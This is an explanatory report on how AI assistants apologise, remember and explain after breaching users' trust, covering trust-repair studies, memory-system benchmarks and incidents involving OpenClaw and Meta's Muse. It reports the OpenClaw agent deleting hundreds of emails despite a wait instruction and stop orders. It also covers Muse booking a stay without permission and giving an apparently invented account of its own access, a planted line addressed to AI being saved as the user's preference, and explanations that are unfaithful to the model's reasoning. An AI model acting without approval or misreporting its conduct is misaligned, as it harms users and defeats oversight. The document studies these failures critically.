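The user discovered the flight from an email, but the assistant could have reported the mistake itself, or the provider could have sent a notice. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared options like these for factual errors. In the study, 120 people talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favourite dish and claimed to love Italian food. During a conversation about health, Drew stated a common misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron.

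After more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew. Another third received it from a web page, and the rest from a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, introduced as an expert. All three corrections reduced belief in the false statement by similar amounts, 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry corrected it and 4.76 when the web page did. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern.

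Participants often took Drew's self-correction as a sign of honesty. When the correction came from elsewhere, some became suspicious of Drew's earlier friendliness. One thought Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". An assistant's warm manner may therefore increase distrust if somebody else reveals its mistake.

Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging the credibility of the chatbot, Drew. But they measured Drew's trustworthiness only at the end, after every participant had received a correction, so they had no rating from before the mistake to compare with. Their design can show that participants trusted Drew more after it corrected itself than after someone else corrected it, but not that Drew kept all the trust it had before. Some participants in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully returned.

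In that group, people who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their minds more after the correction, but the link was close to zero in the other two groups. Sen and Lee recommend that designers build rapport partly so that later corrections will work. The correction in their experiment was accurate, so the people who had opened up to Drew most ended up with better beliefs. If the chatbot had been wrong a second time, the same rapport might have made them worse off.

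This kind of self-correction also requires the assistant to detect its mistake. Drew did not have to, because the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. If an assistant has lost a payment rule from its working text, nothing in that text suggests that the payment was wrong.

### Are a machine's faults permanent?

The sharpest difference from the human experiments concerns blame. An accountant who made a mistake through incompetence repaired more trust by taking the blame than by pointing to outside causes. Turel and Cui found the opposite for AI. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of their paper, describes two experiments in which people made estimates with advice from either an AI or a human expert. In one task they estimated weight, which has a correct answer, and in the other they scored attractiveness, which is more a matter of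 opinion. The adviser was accurate at first, then made an obvious error and either apologised or did nothing.

Turel and Cui measured reliance with a quantity called weight of advice. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the person's first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 60 kilos, the adviser says 80 and the person settles on 70, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. People were less forgiving of the AI than of the human adviser. After the error and the apology, the average weight fell by 0.45 when the adviser was an AI and by 0.34 when it was human.

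A simple apology from the AI did not significantly repair reliance or confidence. Adding a cause to the apology helped in the weight task but not in the attractiveness task. In the weight task, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance than admitting that the AI had limitations. The proposed explanation is that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. A human expert who admits to lacking a skill can learn it, but if people think an AI can't, they will take its admission to mean that it will keep making the same error.

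The wording of the apologies makes this hard to judge. The apology that admitted a limitation said the tool did "not yet support" certain features of the image, implying that it would later. The apology that blamed an outside cause said the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. A user could see that as a defect in how the provider built the AI, no more likely to disappear by the next day than a missing feature. The two apologies therefore differ in where they put the blame, but not clearly in how long the problem will last.

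*I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 150 people made 40 decisions in a stock-market game with recommendations from an AI agent. The agent made an error, then blamed either itself or outside causes. The experiment also compared people who believed AI can improve with people who believed its abilities are fixed. Trust fell less in the first group, but it recovered most among people in the second group who heard the agent blame outside causes.

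This result is the best evidence for Turel and Cui's explanation, which predicts it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the people who thought AI couldn't improve had also lost more trust after the error, so they had more to regain.

*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) used a similar game with 193 people and reports that a machine-like agent repaired trust better by blaming outside causes, while a human-like agent did better by blaming itself. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine that something human-like will learn. According to OwnYourAI, the advice to blame outside causes applies to AI without human-like features, and only in objective tasks. Today's assistants are hard to classify as machine-like or human-like. They have no faces, but they chat in the first person, and one of Drew's users reported forgetting that it was an AI.

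Other results are also mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming external factors repaired trust in a robot best, and blaming a lack of integrity repaired it least. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame and apologised sincerely than when they shifted it to others. The study was small and measured impressions rather than reliance. Blaming another party may also seem less decent to people than blaming missing data.

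A provider can update an assistant, whatever people believe about AI in general. Whether a particular fault is permanent depends on where it lies, and the answer differs across the three versions of the Lisbon story.

If the assistant misread "5/6", the fault was in the model, but a stored note that this user writes the day first could prevent a repeat. The model would be no better at reading dates, so another user could still have the same problem. If the assistant read the rule and paid anyway, a second note repeating the rule would probably do little. The tendency to disregard the rule remains until the provider retrains or replaces the model.

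If the software that summarises every long conversation dropped the rule, the cause was outside the model, but the same software could drop the user's next instruction just as easily. Outside causes in ordinary life, such as traffic or a power cut, tend to go away by themselves, which may be why people find them reassuring, but this fault will remain until someone changes the software. If the user went back to unchecked payments because the fault "wasn't the model's", she would be overtrusting the product.

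The belief that a machine's faults are permanent is too pessimistic about AI in general, but it is sensible to assume that any given fault will persist until somebody makes a specific change. A new note, model or permission setting may be such a change, but the assistant's regret is not. The user can check some of these changes herself. Sen and Lee cite research in which a "model update" raised trust above its original level by showing that the system had improved.

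People seem quite willing to believe in improvement without such evidence. *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025) found that when users regarded an AI as a partner, drawing attention to its ability to learn reduced the harm done by a service failure. After Drew corrected itself, one participant concluded that it "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". The correction had been part of the experiment from the start, so Drew had learned nothing. An assistant that says "I'll learn from this" may be believed just as readily whether or not it saves anything.

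OwnYourAI also reports that the researchers think a deceitful apology, which blames outside causes for an internal fault, might be permissible in some settings, such as a navigation aid that needs to keep users calm. That reasoning doesn't apply to the Lisbon case, because the user has plenty of time to take in the truth and needs to know the real cause to decide which tasks to leave to the assistant.

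### What carries over to assistants

The distinction between inability and disregard seems to carry over well to machines. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf), a lab study of people working with a robot, found that competence breaches mainly reduced trust in the robot's performance, while integrity breaches did more damage to moral trust. For competence breaches, reasonable evidence also favors an apology over a denial. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which reviews earlier work on robots, describes an apology that accepts blame as a robust baseline across different failures. It adds that a denial can do worse than not attempting a repair.

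Even a successful apology usually restores only part of the lost trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), trust in a construction robot fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the robot failed to deliver material. Trust rose to 65.6 when the robot apologised with a sad face, which recovered 44 per cent of the loss. In a second task, the robot recovered 38 per cent.

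The advantage of denying an integrity breach has not carried over to machines as clearly. Sebo and colleagues found no significant benefit in their trust ratings, and Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did after either kind of breach. The difference may be partly due to the strength of the evidence, since Echo's opponents had seen what it did, whereas the accountant's denial worked best while her guilt was in doubt. To find out whether people are less tolerant of a lying machine, researchers would have to compare responses to a person and a robot when the evidence against each is the same.

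Advice about blame is the least safe to apply from the human experiments to machines. After a competence breach, accepting blame helped the accountant and the human-like investment agent regain trust, but blaming outside causes helped the machine-like agent and the AI that estimated weight.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from brief encounters. The scouting missions lasted about 12 minutes each, and Drew's users interacted with it for 15 minutes. The workers in *Who's Sorry Now* were not the people the chatbot had failed. Participants lost points in a game or walked near a virtual explosion, but none found an unapproved charge on their own card. The adviser in Quinn's taxi task failed repeatedly, but people had first used it that day and would not use it again.

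Few of the experiments measured whether people would let a machine act without checking it, although weight of advice is a fairly close measure. An experiment on the Lisbon user's situation would need people who had used the same assistant for months and had their own money at risk. It would also need to record both how often they checked its work after the apology and how often they should have checked it.

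## What does persistent memory change after a breach?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw to help tidy her email. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was already archiving old messages when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent eventually began clearing out the inbox anyway. She told it twice to stop, then ran to her Mac Mini and killed the processes by hand. It had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

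Yue then asked the agent what had happened, since she had told it to wait for approval. It said that it remembered the rule and had violated it, and that she had a right to be upset. It wrote the rule into its memory file, MEMORY.md, and promised not to break it again.

Commenters suggested, and Tom's Hardware accepts, that the large inbox filled the context window and triggered compaction, which didn't keep the user's instruction intact. If so, the agent probably wasn't working from that instruction when it deleted the emails. It could have written a convincing confession from her question alone, because the question had just restated the instruction.

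Because the agent had persistent memory, it could do more than apologise. It could make a change that would still be there the next day, and Yue could open MEMORY.md to check it. The change also addresses the suspected cause, because text in that file survives compaction.

But the file can't make the agent obey. Yue's two orders to stop were among the newest messages in the conversation, so compaction probably doesn't explain why the agent ignored them. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a hard-coded command, a plain "stop", which suggests that software could have halted the agent when her messages did not. The new rule in MEMORY.md is more text for the model to read, and the model could ignore it as it ignored her messages. The agent also wrote the rule itself and can presumably shorten or remove it later.

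Another repair would be to keep tool results from crowding out instructions. Yue's rule was one sentence, and the emails took up most of the context. Franke (2026), in *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, tested software that lets a model replace old tool results with short notes while keeping the originals in an archive. The model can't archive the user's instructions. In one debugging task followed by an unrelated job, the final context held about 232,000 tokens instead of 912,000, although the work took 17 per cent longer. A second comparison produced no saving, so the method may help only when tools return a lot of irrelevant text, as an inbox seems likely to do.

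### How a saved correction fails

After a breach, users often correct the assistant, and the assistant says it has made a note. Tests of memory software suggest that users should check the note.

In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) distinguish three errors a model can make when it turns conversation into stored memory. It can omit something important, corrupt something correct, or hallucinate something nobody said. They compared eight memory systems on a benchmark with 30,073 turns of dialogue from 20 users. When the dialogue called for a change to an existing memory, the systems omitted it between 49 and 94 per cent of the time. Hallucinated updates were much rarer, at 0.4 to 4.6 per cent.

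A corrupted note can be worse than a missing one because it looks correct. In one example, none of a church's mosaics had survived, according to the source text, but the system stored a description of lively mosaics covering the walls and dome. The same kind of error could reverse an instruction such as "don't pay without asking", which also depends on a single negation.

The paper's own system, TrustMem, uses a second language model during training to check that each memory update covers the new information, preserves valid older memories and adds only what the evidence supports. Training then favours updates that score well. TrustMem had the lowest omission rate of the eight systems, but it was still 49 per cent. A simpler safeguard could be to show users the exact words the product has saved and ask whether they are right.

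An assistant may also save a rule the user never agreed to. Suppose it apologizes for the Lisbon flight and writes, "From now on I'll ask before any payment over 100 euros." The user replies, "Can you get my money back?" She hasn't accepted the offer, which is weaker than the rule she gave in January. If the memory system stores it as her preference, the assistant will be able to spend up to 100 euros without asking her.

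*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of mistake. In one of its 160 scenarios, an assistant offers to accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user makes that the default. In another, she instead asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later, a colleague invites her for birthday drinks. The assistant should accept at once in the first version and ask her in the second, and it scores only if it gets both right. The paper tested four memory systems and four models, and the best combination got both right in 23 per cent of the pairs.

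Chen and colleagues also examined the stored records of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the ignored proposals still in memory, the agents had recorded 86 to 100 per cent as confirmed information or facts about the user.

Assistants also had difficulty replacing an old rule. When a user accepted an arrangement and later revised it, assistants with memory systems acted correctly in 40 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 74 per cent when the model could read the full conversation. In 94 per cent of cases, one system had stored enough to show whether the user had accepted a proposal, but its search never retrieved that evidence. Short replies often contained no words about the topic for the search to match. A search would probably miss an angry "never do that again" for the same reason.

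Even if the assistant saves the correction, the original error may remain in memory. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, put a false statement into the third turn of 15-turn conversations and tracked it for the next 12 turns. They varied whether the error entered the memory, the conversation that shaped the user's next question, both or neither, to see which route made it persist.

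One turn after the error, it appeared in ordinary replies 58 to 64 percentage points more often than in conversations without it, depending on the model. By the twelfth turn, the difference was only 4 to 7 points. The error lasted longer in stored memory and in answers to direct questions about it, so a user who hasn't seen a mistake reappear for a week can't conclude that it is gone.

In a further test with one of the models, the researchers repaired the conversation, the memory or both, then asked direct questions. The table shows how much more often the error appeared than in a clean conversation.

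| What the researchers repaired | Remaining error, in percentage points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.8 | – |
| Conversation only | 12.9 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 | 98.3% |

An apology with a correction in the chat matches, at best, the second row. To reach the last row, an assistant would also have to find and change whatever it had stored. The researchers could copy the clean memory from a parallel conversation without the error, which an assistant would not have. They also used small models with 7 billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products.

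Adding a correction without retiring the old note can be worse than having no memory. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent that only added notes scored 0.21, and one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Changes the user never announces

Users don't always say when they want something different. After the flight, the user might remove her card from the assistant's settings or start booking her own trains. A human assistant would take either as a sign that she wants something different.

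A December 2026 study of nine models suggests that AI assistants often fail to recognise that a user's preference has changed when an event only implies it. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said* (2026) describes the study, but it is satire written by an AI model, so its figures are second-hand. It reports near-perfect accuracy when users said that a preference had changed. When an event implied the change, the models got 2.2 to 13.3 per cent right, which was worse than guessing, while people got 93.3 per cent. Some models correctly interpreted the event in their written reasoning but were no more likely to act on it.

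Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but the assistants then began to override users' explicitly stated preferences.

An assistant can get permissions wrong by inferring too little or too much from what a user does. In the first case, it will keep offering to pay with a card the user no longer lets it use. In the second, it may notice that she approved its last five bookings and conclude that she no longer wants to be asked. A sensible design would let the assistant ask more often after an ambiguous event, but require an explicit statement from her before it asks less.

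Assistants can rely on an outdated preference even when the user has explicitly changed it. In one set of 600 dialogues in *When Context Changes* (2026), users clearly changed a preference, then moved on to other preferences and small talk. Each dialogue ended with a question that named the changed preference. Only 396 answers gave the current value, and 82 gave the old one. The intervening conversation may explain why these results were worse than Barlark's.

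*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) recommends that an assistant act on settled preferences, ask about unclear ones and correct course when a preference changes. The models it tested relied on the old preference in all three situations. In one example, a user who likes savoury food begins visiting bakeries and later says she has come to enjoy something sweet. An assistant that still recommends savoury food has retrieved her history correctly but failed to recognise that her preference changed.

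A rule can also outlast the user's reason for making it. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the useful writing in his field then moved to preprints and company papers, but the tool kept filtering them out for months. He saw no error message, since the only symptom was missing papers. People may write especially broad rules just after a breach. If the user tells her assistant never to touch her travel again, she could ask it to bring the rule up for review in six months.

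### When the assistant fails to forget

Some breaches concern the memory itself. In August 2026 Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, disconnected the personal assistant Instinct from her Google account. Three hours later it summarised some of her emails. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claire Vo*, Instinct had kept copies of messages it had indexed earlier, and the last email it had stored dated from before the disconnection. Nothing confirmed that it still had access to her account.

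So the disconnection may have worked as designed, by cutting off new email. Vo's report is still evidence of a breach, because someone who disconnects an assistant from her email can reasonably expect it to stop using that email. An apology for "accessing your account" would be wrong about what happened, and an assurance that the connector was off would not address the assistant's continued use of her email.

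The word "forget" can also mislead users about what has been deleted. A December 2026 press release from Mozilla and the AI institute Mila, *Your AI agent remembers. Can you trust it?* (WebWire), mentions an investigation into a personal agent whose "Forget" function hid messages from the user without erasing them. The release names neither the agent nor the investigators, so the claim is hard to assess.

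SurrealDB, a database company, offers storage for agents' memories. Its documentation page *Forgetting memories* explains that, by default, deleting a record removes it from search results but keeps it in storage. To erase the record permanently, for example to meet a legal request, a developer must add a purge option.

When an assistant replies "I've forgotten that", it could mean that it will stop mentioning the matter, that its searches will no longer find it, or that the data is gone. Meta tells users they can delete a saved detail with a message such as "Forget that I'm a vegan." This deletes the detail itself, but a summary or profile made from the same chat may remain.

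Suppose a user asks her assistant to forget her job search. It says it has, but a month later it mentions the search in a draft to a colleague. The cause might be a leftover summary, which would be a fault in the product, but she will probably think the assistant lied. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, false assurances did lasting damage to trust. The assistant would do better to say what it deleted and what remains: "I deleted the saved note. The original chat is still in your history."

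An assistant can describe a deletion exactly only if it has information from the product about what kind of deletion took place. Mila and Mozilla propose a standard document, the Agent Memory System Card, in which a provider would state what the system remembers, where it stores the data and what users can view, edit and delete. They have also released a test that scores memory systems on privacy, security and user control as well as performance and efficiency. Developers have mostly measured how quickly and accurately memory helps an agent answer questions, according to WebWire.

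### Keeping a record of the breach

With a record of the breach, an assistant can remind the user of it before her next purchase and tell her what has changed since. The provider can also use the record to count repeated failures. But the record holds details of her spending and complaints, and each stored note takes some of the model's attention away from the others. Illingworth cites an Anthropic comparison of two models playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The comparison shows that a large memory doesn't guarantee competence, though two runs don't prove that fewer notes are better.

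A record's content matters more than its length. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), recommends separating approved instructions, durable information and temporary working notes. Otherwise a memory file gradually fills with old decisions, duplicated facts and guesses, and becomes harder to trust even though anyone can read it. Chen and colleagues built a ledger with a similar purpose, which lists who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which part of the conversation supports the entry.

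For the Lisbon flight, a record on these lines could look like this.

| Part | Entry | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Ask me before you pay for anything." Given by the user in January. | The user |
| Event | Paid 640 euros for a flight in April. No approval found. | Nobody, but the user can add a comment or delete it |
| Cause | Not established. The rule was missing from the summary. | The provider, with evidence |
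| Repair | The software now blocks payments until the user approves them. | The software that controls payments |

The model may not edit any of these entries. It could propose a change, but the software would write the event from the payment log, and the user would confirm the instruction. These limits exist because a model that rewrites its own notes can accidentally lose or reverse them. After a few rounds of consolidation, "paid without approval" could become "user is careful about money", which makes the breach sound like one of the user's traits.

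The user also needs to be able to read the whole record. AI Engineer's *Agent memory*, which draws on 2026 conference talks, describes tests of consumer assistants by a speaker named Khemani. Khemani could identify a wrong claim in the profile ChatGPT builds in the background, but could not inspect the raw profile in the settings. If the breach record were part of such a profile, a user who disagreed with the record would have to dispute it with the assistant without being able to read it.

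An assistant should also record where each instruction came from, because a third party can plant one. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a local news article that contained one visible line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's own preference in every trial. Someone could use the same method to plant a line in a web page saying that the user has agreed to automatic payments. A ledger that accepts instructions only from the user's own messages would not store such a line.

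Other people may also share the memory. If a company gives its staff a shared assistant, an employee's complaint could become visible to her manager. Mila and Mozilla identify this as a problem for future work. Until someone solves it, the record of a breach should probably be visible only to the person who was let down.

The assistant should also check its record of the breach before it acts, rather than when a related topic comes up. A search by topic might retrieve the record whenever the user mentions Lisbon, even to ask for a custard tart recipe, and miss it when she orders printer ink. Chen and colleagues' software checks its ledger just before the assistant does something consequential, such as sending a message or making a purchase. It can also go back to the original conversation to look for an agreement or revision that the ledger left out.

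With one memory system, these additions raised the share of pairs in which assistants handled both the accepted and the ignored proposal correctly, without any change to the models. The share rose from 17 to 36 per cent with one model and from 21 to 51 per cent with another. Unauthorised actions fell from 30 to 9 per cent with the first model and from 44 to 8 per cent with the second.

Much of that gain may come from the check before acting. When Chen and colleagues gave a control version the same rules and the original conversation but no ledger, it did worse than the full software with one model and about as well with the other. Giving the model the complete conversation was not enough alone, since 71 per cent of the errors in that condition occurred even though the evidence was available. For the user with the Lisbon flight, a mandatory check before each payment would therefore help more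 than a carefully kept file.

### Who benefits when the record disappears?

The user should be able to delete the assistant's record of the breach. It is about her money and her private arrangements, and she may be tired of the subject. If the assistant kept the record against her wishes, it would breach her trust again.

But the record is also part of the assistant's history. If it disappears, the next unapproved payment looks like the first. The user may have forgotten the details by then, and a family member who starts using the account later would never have known them. A provider that automatically deleted complaints after 30 days could call this a privacy feature while making its product look more reliable.

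The record of a breach should be deleted only when the user has read it and chooses to give up the evidence. An assistant that offers to "put this behind us" by clearing its memory is asking her to give up evidence against it. A memory summary that leaves out the breach removes that evidence without her consent.

The provider could still track how often the product fails by keeping a count of unapproved payments that contains no names, amounts or messages. If she agrees, the assistant's own memory could keep a bare note that the user deleted an incident record. Without that note, if she asks whether it has ever paid without permission, the assistant should answer that it has no record of doing so, because it can't honestly say that it never has.

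Franke's archive keeps a recoverable original of anything the model sets aside. This is useful during a long task, but if the user has asked for an erasure, a recoverable original means that the erasure failed. A product that can both set material aside and erase it needs a separate command for each, and "forget" is too vague a name for either.

### Do remembered complaints make an assistant too deferential?

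After a complaint, the assistant might store "the user was very upset about an unapproved payment". This note could affect answers that have nothing to do with payments, even though it is accurate and may seem considerate.

*Remembered as Brief* offers the closest evidence. It tested a stored description of a user who becomes anxious easily, finds numbers and forms difficult, and asks for gentle language that doesn't make tasks feel overwhelming. On unrelated topics, four of five models left out critical information 5 to 14 percentage points more often. In 75 to 94 per cent of these omissions, the user had no sign that anything was missing.

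Even without an instruction to be gentle, describing the user as anxious and bad with numbers still raised the rate of missing information by 7 to 12 points in three of the models. By analogy, a note about the user's anger could lead an assistant to leave out a baggage fee or a visa deadline because the news might upset her again, so complaining would leave her worse informed.

The experiment measured omissions, but deference also includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. Researchers could test this by having a user insist on a mistaken date and comparing how often the assistant agrees with and without a stored complaint. If the complaint makes agreement more likely, it could cause another failure like the misread "5/6", this time because the assistant deferred to the user instead of questioning what she typed.

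The user wants the assistant to follow her rule about payments more strictly, and it can do so without becoming more reluctant to contradict her about dates or fees. The rule "ask before paying" limits the extra deference to payments, while a description of her temper sets no such limit. It is therefore safer to store the instruction and the event and leave out her mood.

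## Can an assistant say truthfully why it failed?

After a failure, most users will ask the assistant why it happened. In the Lisbon case the assistant would almost certainly have an answer, which would probably help, since people tended to prefer chatbot apologies that explained the mistake. But the assistant may have no more information about the cause than the user does. In September 2026 a columnist asked Meta's agent Muse how it knew about his private messages, and Muse seems to have made up the explanation it gave him.

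### Did Muse read the messages?

Jason Aten, a technology writer for *Inc.*, was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent him a notification suggesting the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. In TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten says he never gave Muse permission to read his messages and remembers choosing not to.

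When Aten asked Muse how this had happened, it replied that it was syncing his "device notifications", according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026). Aten concluded that Muse was passing on text from the banners that a Mac displays when a message arrives. He also said that Full Disk Access, the Mac setting that lets an app read all the data on the machine, was off.

Meta denied that Muse had read anything without permission. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said users must switch on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. "It can't read your Messages unless you do this," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Express Tribune's *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said users must also confirm Full Disk Access in the Mac's own settings, after which Muse restarts. Until then,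 the options for Messages are greyed out. Singleton said even a bug in Muse couldn't get around these protections. As for the "device notifications", he said the AI had become confused and given a wrong explanation.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an independent developer, describes testing part of this. He added code to his own Mac app to open the database where Messages keeps its texts, and the operating system blocked it. He then tried to control another app that did have Full Disk Access, and the Mac displayed a permission request that he thinks Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Meta was probably right about the database and that Muse had "clearly" hallucinated its explanation.

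His tests show what a Mac normally allows, but not how Aten's Mac was set up that day. In a later column, Aten said he had declined to connect Messages but afterwards found the connection enabled in Muse's settings. Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, quotes this and still finds the circumstances confusing. If Singleton described the settings correctly, nobody could have enabled the connection while Full Disk Access was off. Either a setting changed or somebody's account is wrong. Reece thought it would be very hard to work out which.

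Meta and Reece therefore agree with Muse's critics on one point, that its explanation was unreliable. TechRadar went further and wrote that Muse had lied. An invented explanation may come from a lack of capacity. But a user who catches the assistant saying something false about its own conduct will probably see disregard for the truth, which makes the explanation a second breach, this time of integrity.

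It can also lead the user to the wrong remedy. If Aten had believed Muse, he might have turned off his notifications and thought the problem solved, even if Muse had some other way to read his messages.

### Leaked or invented?

In November Reuters reported on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta staff complained about Muse. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises them. During a chat about weather for fishing, Muse told one employee the balances of a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account, down to the cent. It offered to message a seller about a coffee table for another employee, who said this was "not my conversation". A third said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

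The staff worried that Muse was mixing up accounts and showing them other people's data. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team suggested that built-in prompts were the cause. These push Muse to contact users between sessions, and it appeared to be making up things to tell them. He said the inventions tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security.

Constantin writes that Reuters could not establish whether Muse was displaying real data or inventing it. But Ma (2026), describing the same report in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*, says that the out-of-context messages were confirmed hallucinations, without naming who confirmed them. Meta called the cases isolated, said it had fixed many of them, and pointed out that employees use different versions of Muse from the public.

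An employee could settle part of the question by comparing the balances in the message with her own bank accounts. If they matched, Muse had somehow obtained her data. If they didn't, she couldn't tell whether they belonged to a stranger or to nobody. Meta could search its records for the conversation that produced the message and check whether any other user's data had entered it. Asking Muse wouldn't help, because a system that can invent a bank balance can also invent a source for it.

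At least one of the complaints involved real messages. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she said she had not given Muse access to other apps. Reuters reproduced this kind of access with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. A colleague of the employee had found this permission turned on by default, but Meta told Ma that Android users must opt in. On a Mac, Muse used accessibility and screenshot tools, which Meta says the user must also approve. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

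These results make the September dispute harder to settle. "I was syncing your notifications" could have been an accurate explanation on an Android phone. On a Mac, there was at least one way to read messages on the screen without opening the database Reece tested. There is no evidence that Muse read Aten's messages this way or that he had approved it, but Meta's answer about Full Disk Access does not rule out that it did.

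### Why a model invents a cause

A language model answers "Why did you do that?" as it answers any other question, by producing text that is likely to follow the text before it. It has learned from so many explanations that it can produce a fluent one for almost any event. An assistant that mentions a private message has plausibly seen a notification, so Muse could give that explanation without checking anything. A model can also take its answer from the wording of the question, as OpenClaw may have done when it confessed to breaking a rule that its user had just repeated.

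The model often can't read the facts it needs to explain a failure truthfully. In Muse, for example, Sentinel decides whether to let an action through, and Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Unless the product passes Sentinel's decision and the relevant permission back to the model as text, the model can only guess why an action got through. Similarly, when a user asks about one of Muse's unprompted messages, the model may see the message but not the built-in prompt that led to it.

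Context compaction can leave an assistant with no record of why it failed. In the third version of the Lisbon story, nothing in the summary shows that a rule is missing. If the user asks why the assistant ignored her, it might reply that it put too much weight on the expiring fare. That answer would give a motive for breaking a rule the assistant no longer had.

Even a complete record of the conversation would not show how the model arrived at its words, because that happens in calculations inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of those calculations while Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the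 1, as taught in school.

People also give wrong explanations for their own behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right most often, about 40 per cent of the time. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had mattered. They weren't lying, because they had no way to observe the real influence. But a person who reads someone else's letter normally remembers doing so, whereas an assistant may have no access even to what it did.

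### How accurate are models' accounts of themselves?

Researchers can check a model's explanation against the real cause of its answer if they plant that cause themselves. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote out reasons for choosing it. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting such answers and found only one that mentioned the pattern.

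Those older models did not write out long reasoning before answering, as newer ones do. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of the newer kind by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so users shouldn't treat detail as evidence that an explanation is true.

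Both papers examined reasoning written before the answer, but a user who has been let down asks for an explanation afterwards. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) comes closer to that situation. It tests whether a model can introspect, meaning that its report about its internal state depends on that state and isn't just a plausible guess. Lindsey inserted a pattern of activity representing a particular concept into Claude's network, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings.

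In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's own reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also inserted the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it. So its judgment about whether the word was its own drew on its internal activity, but the reason it gave was still false. Assistants may well have improved since, but a user cannot tell an answer based on introspection from a guess.

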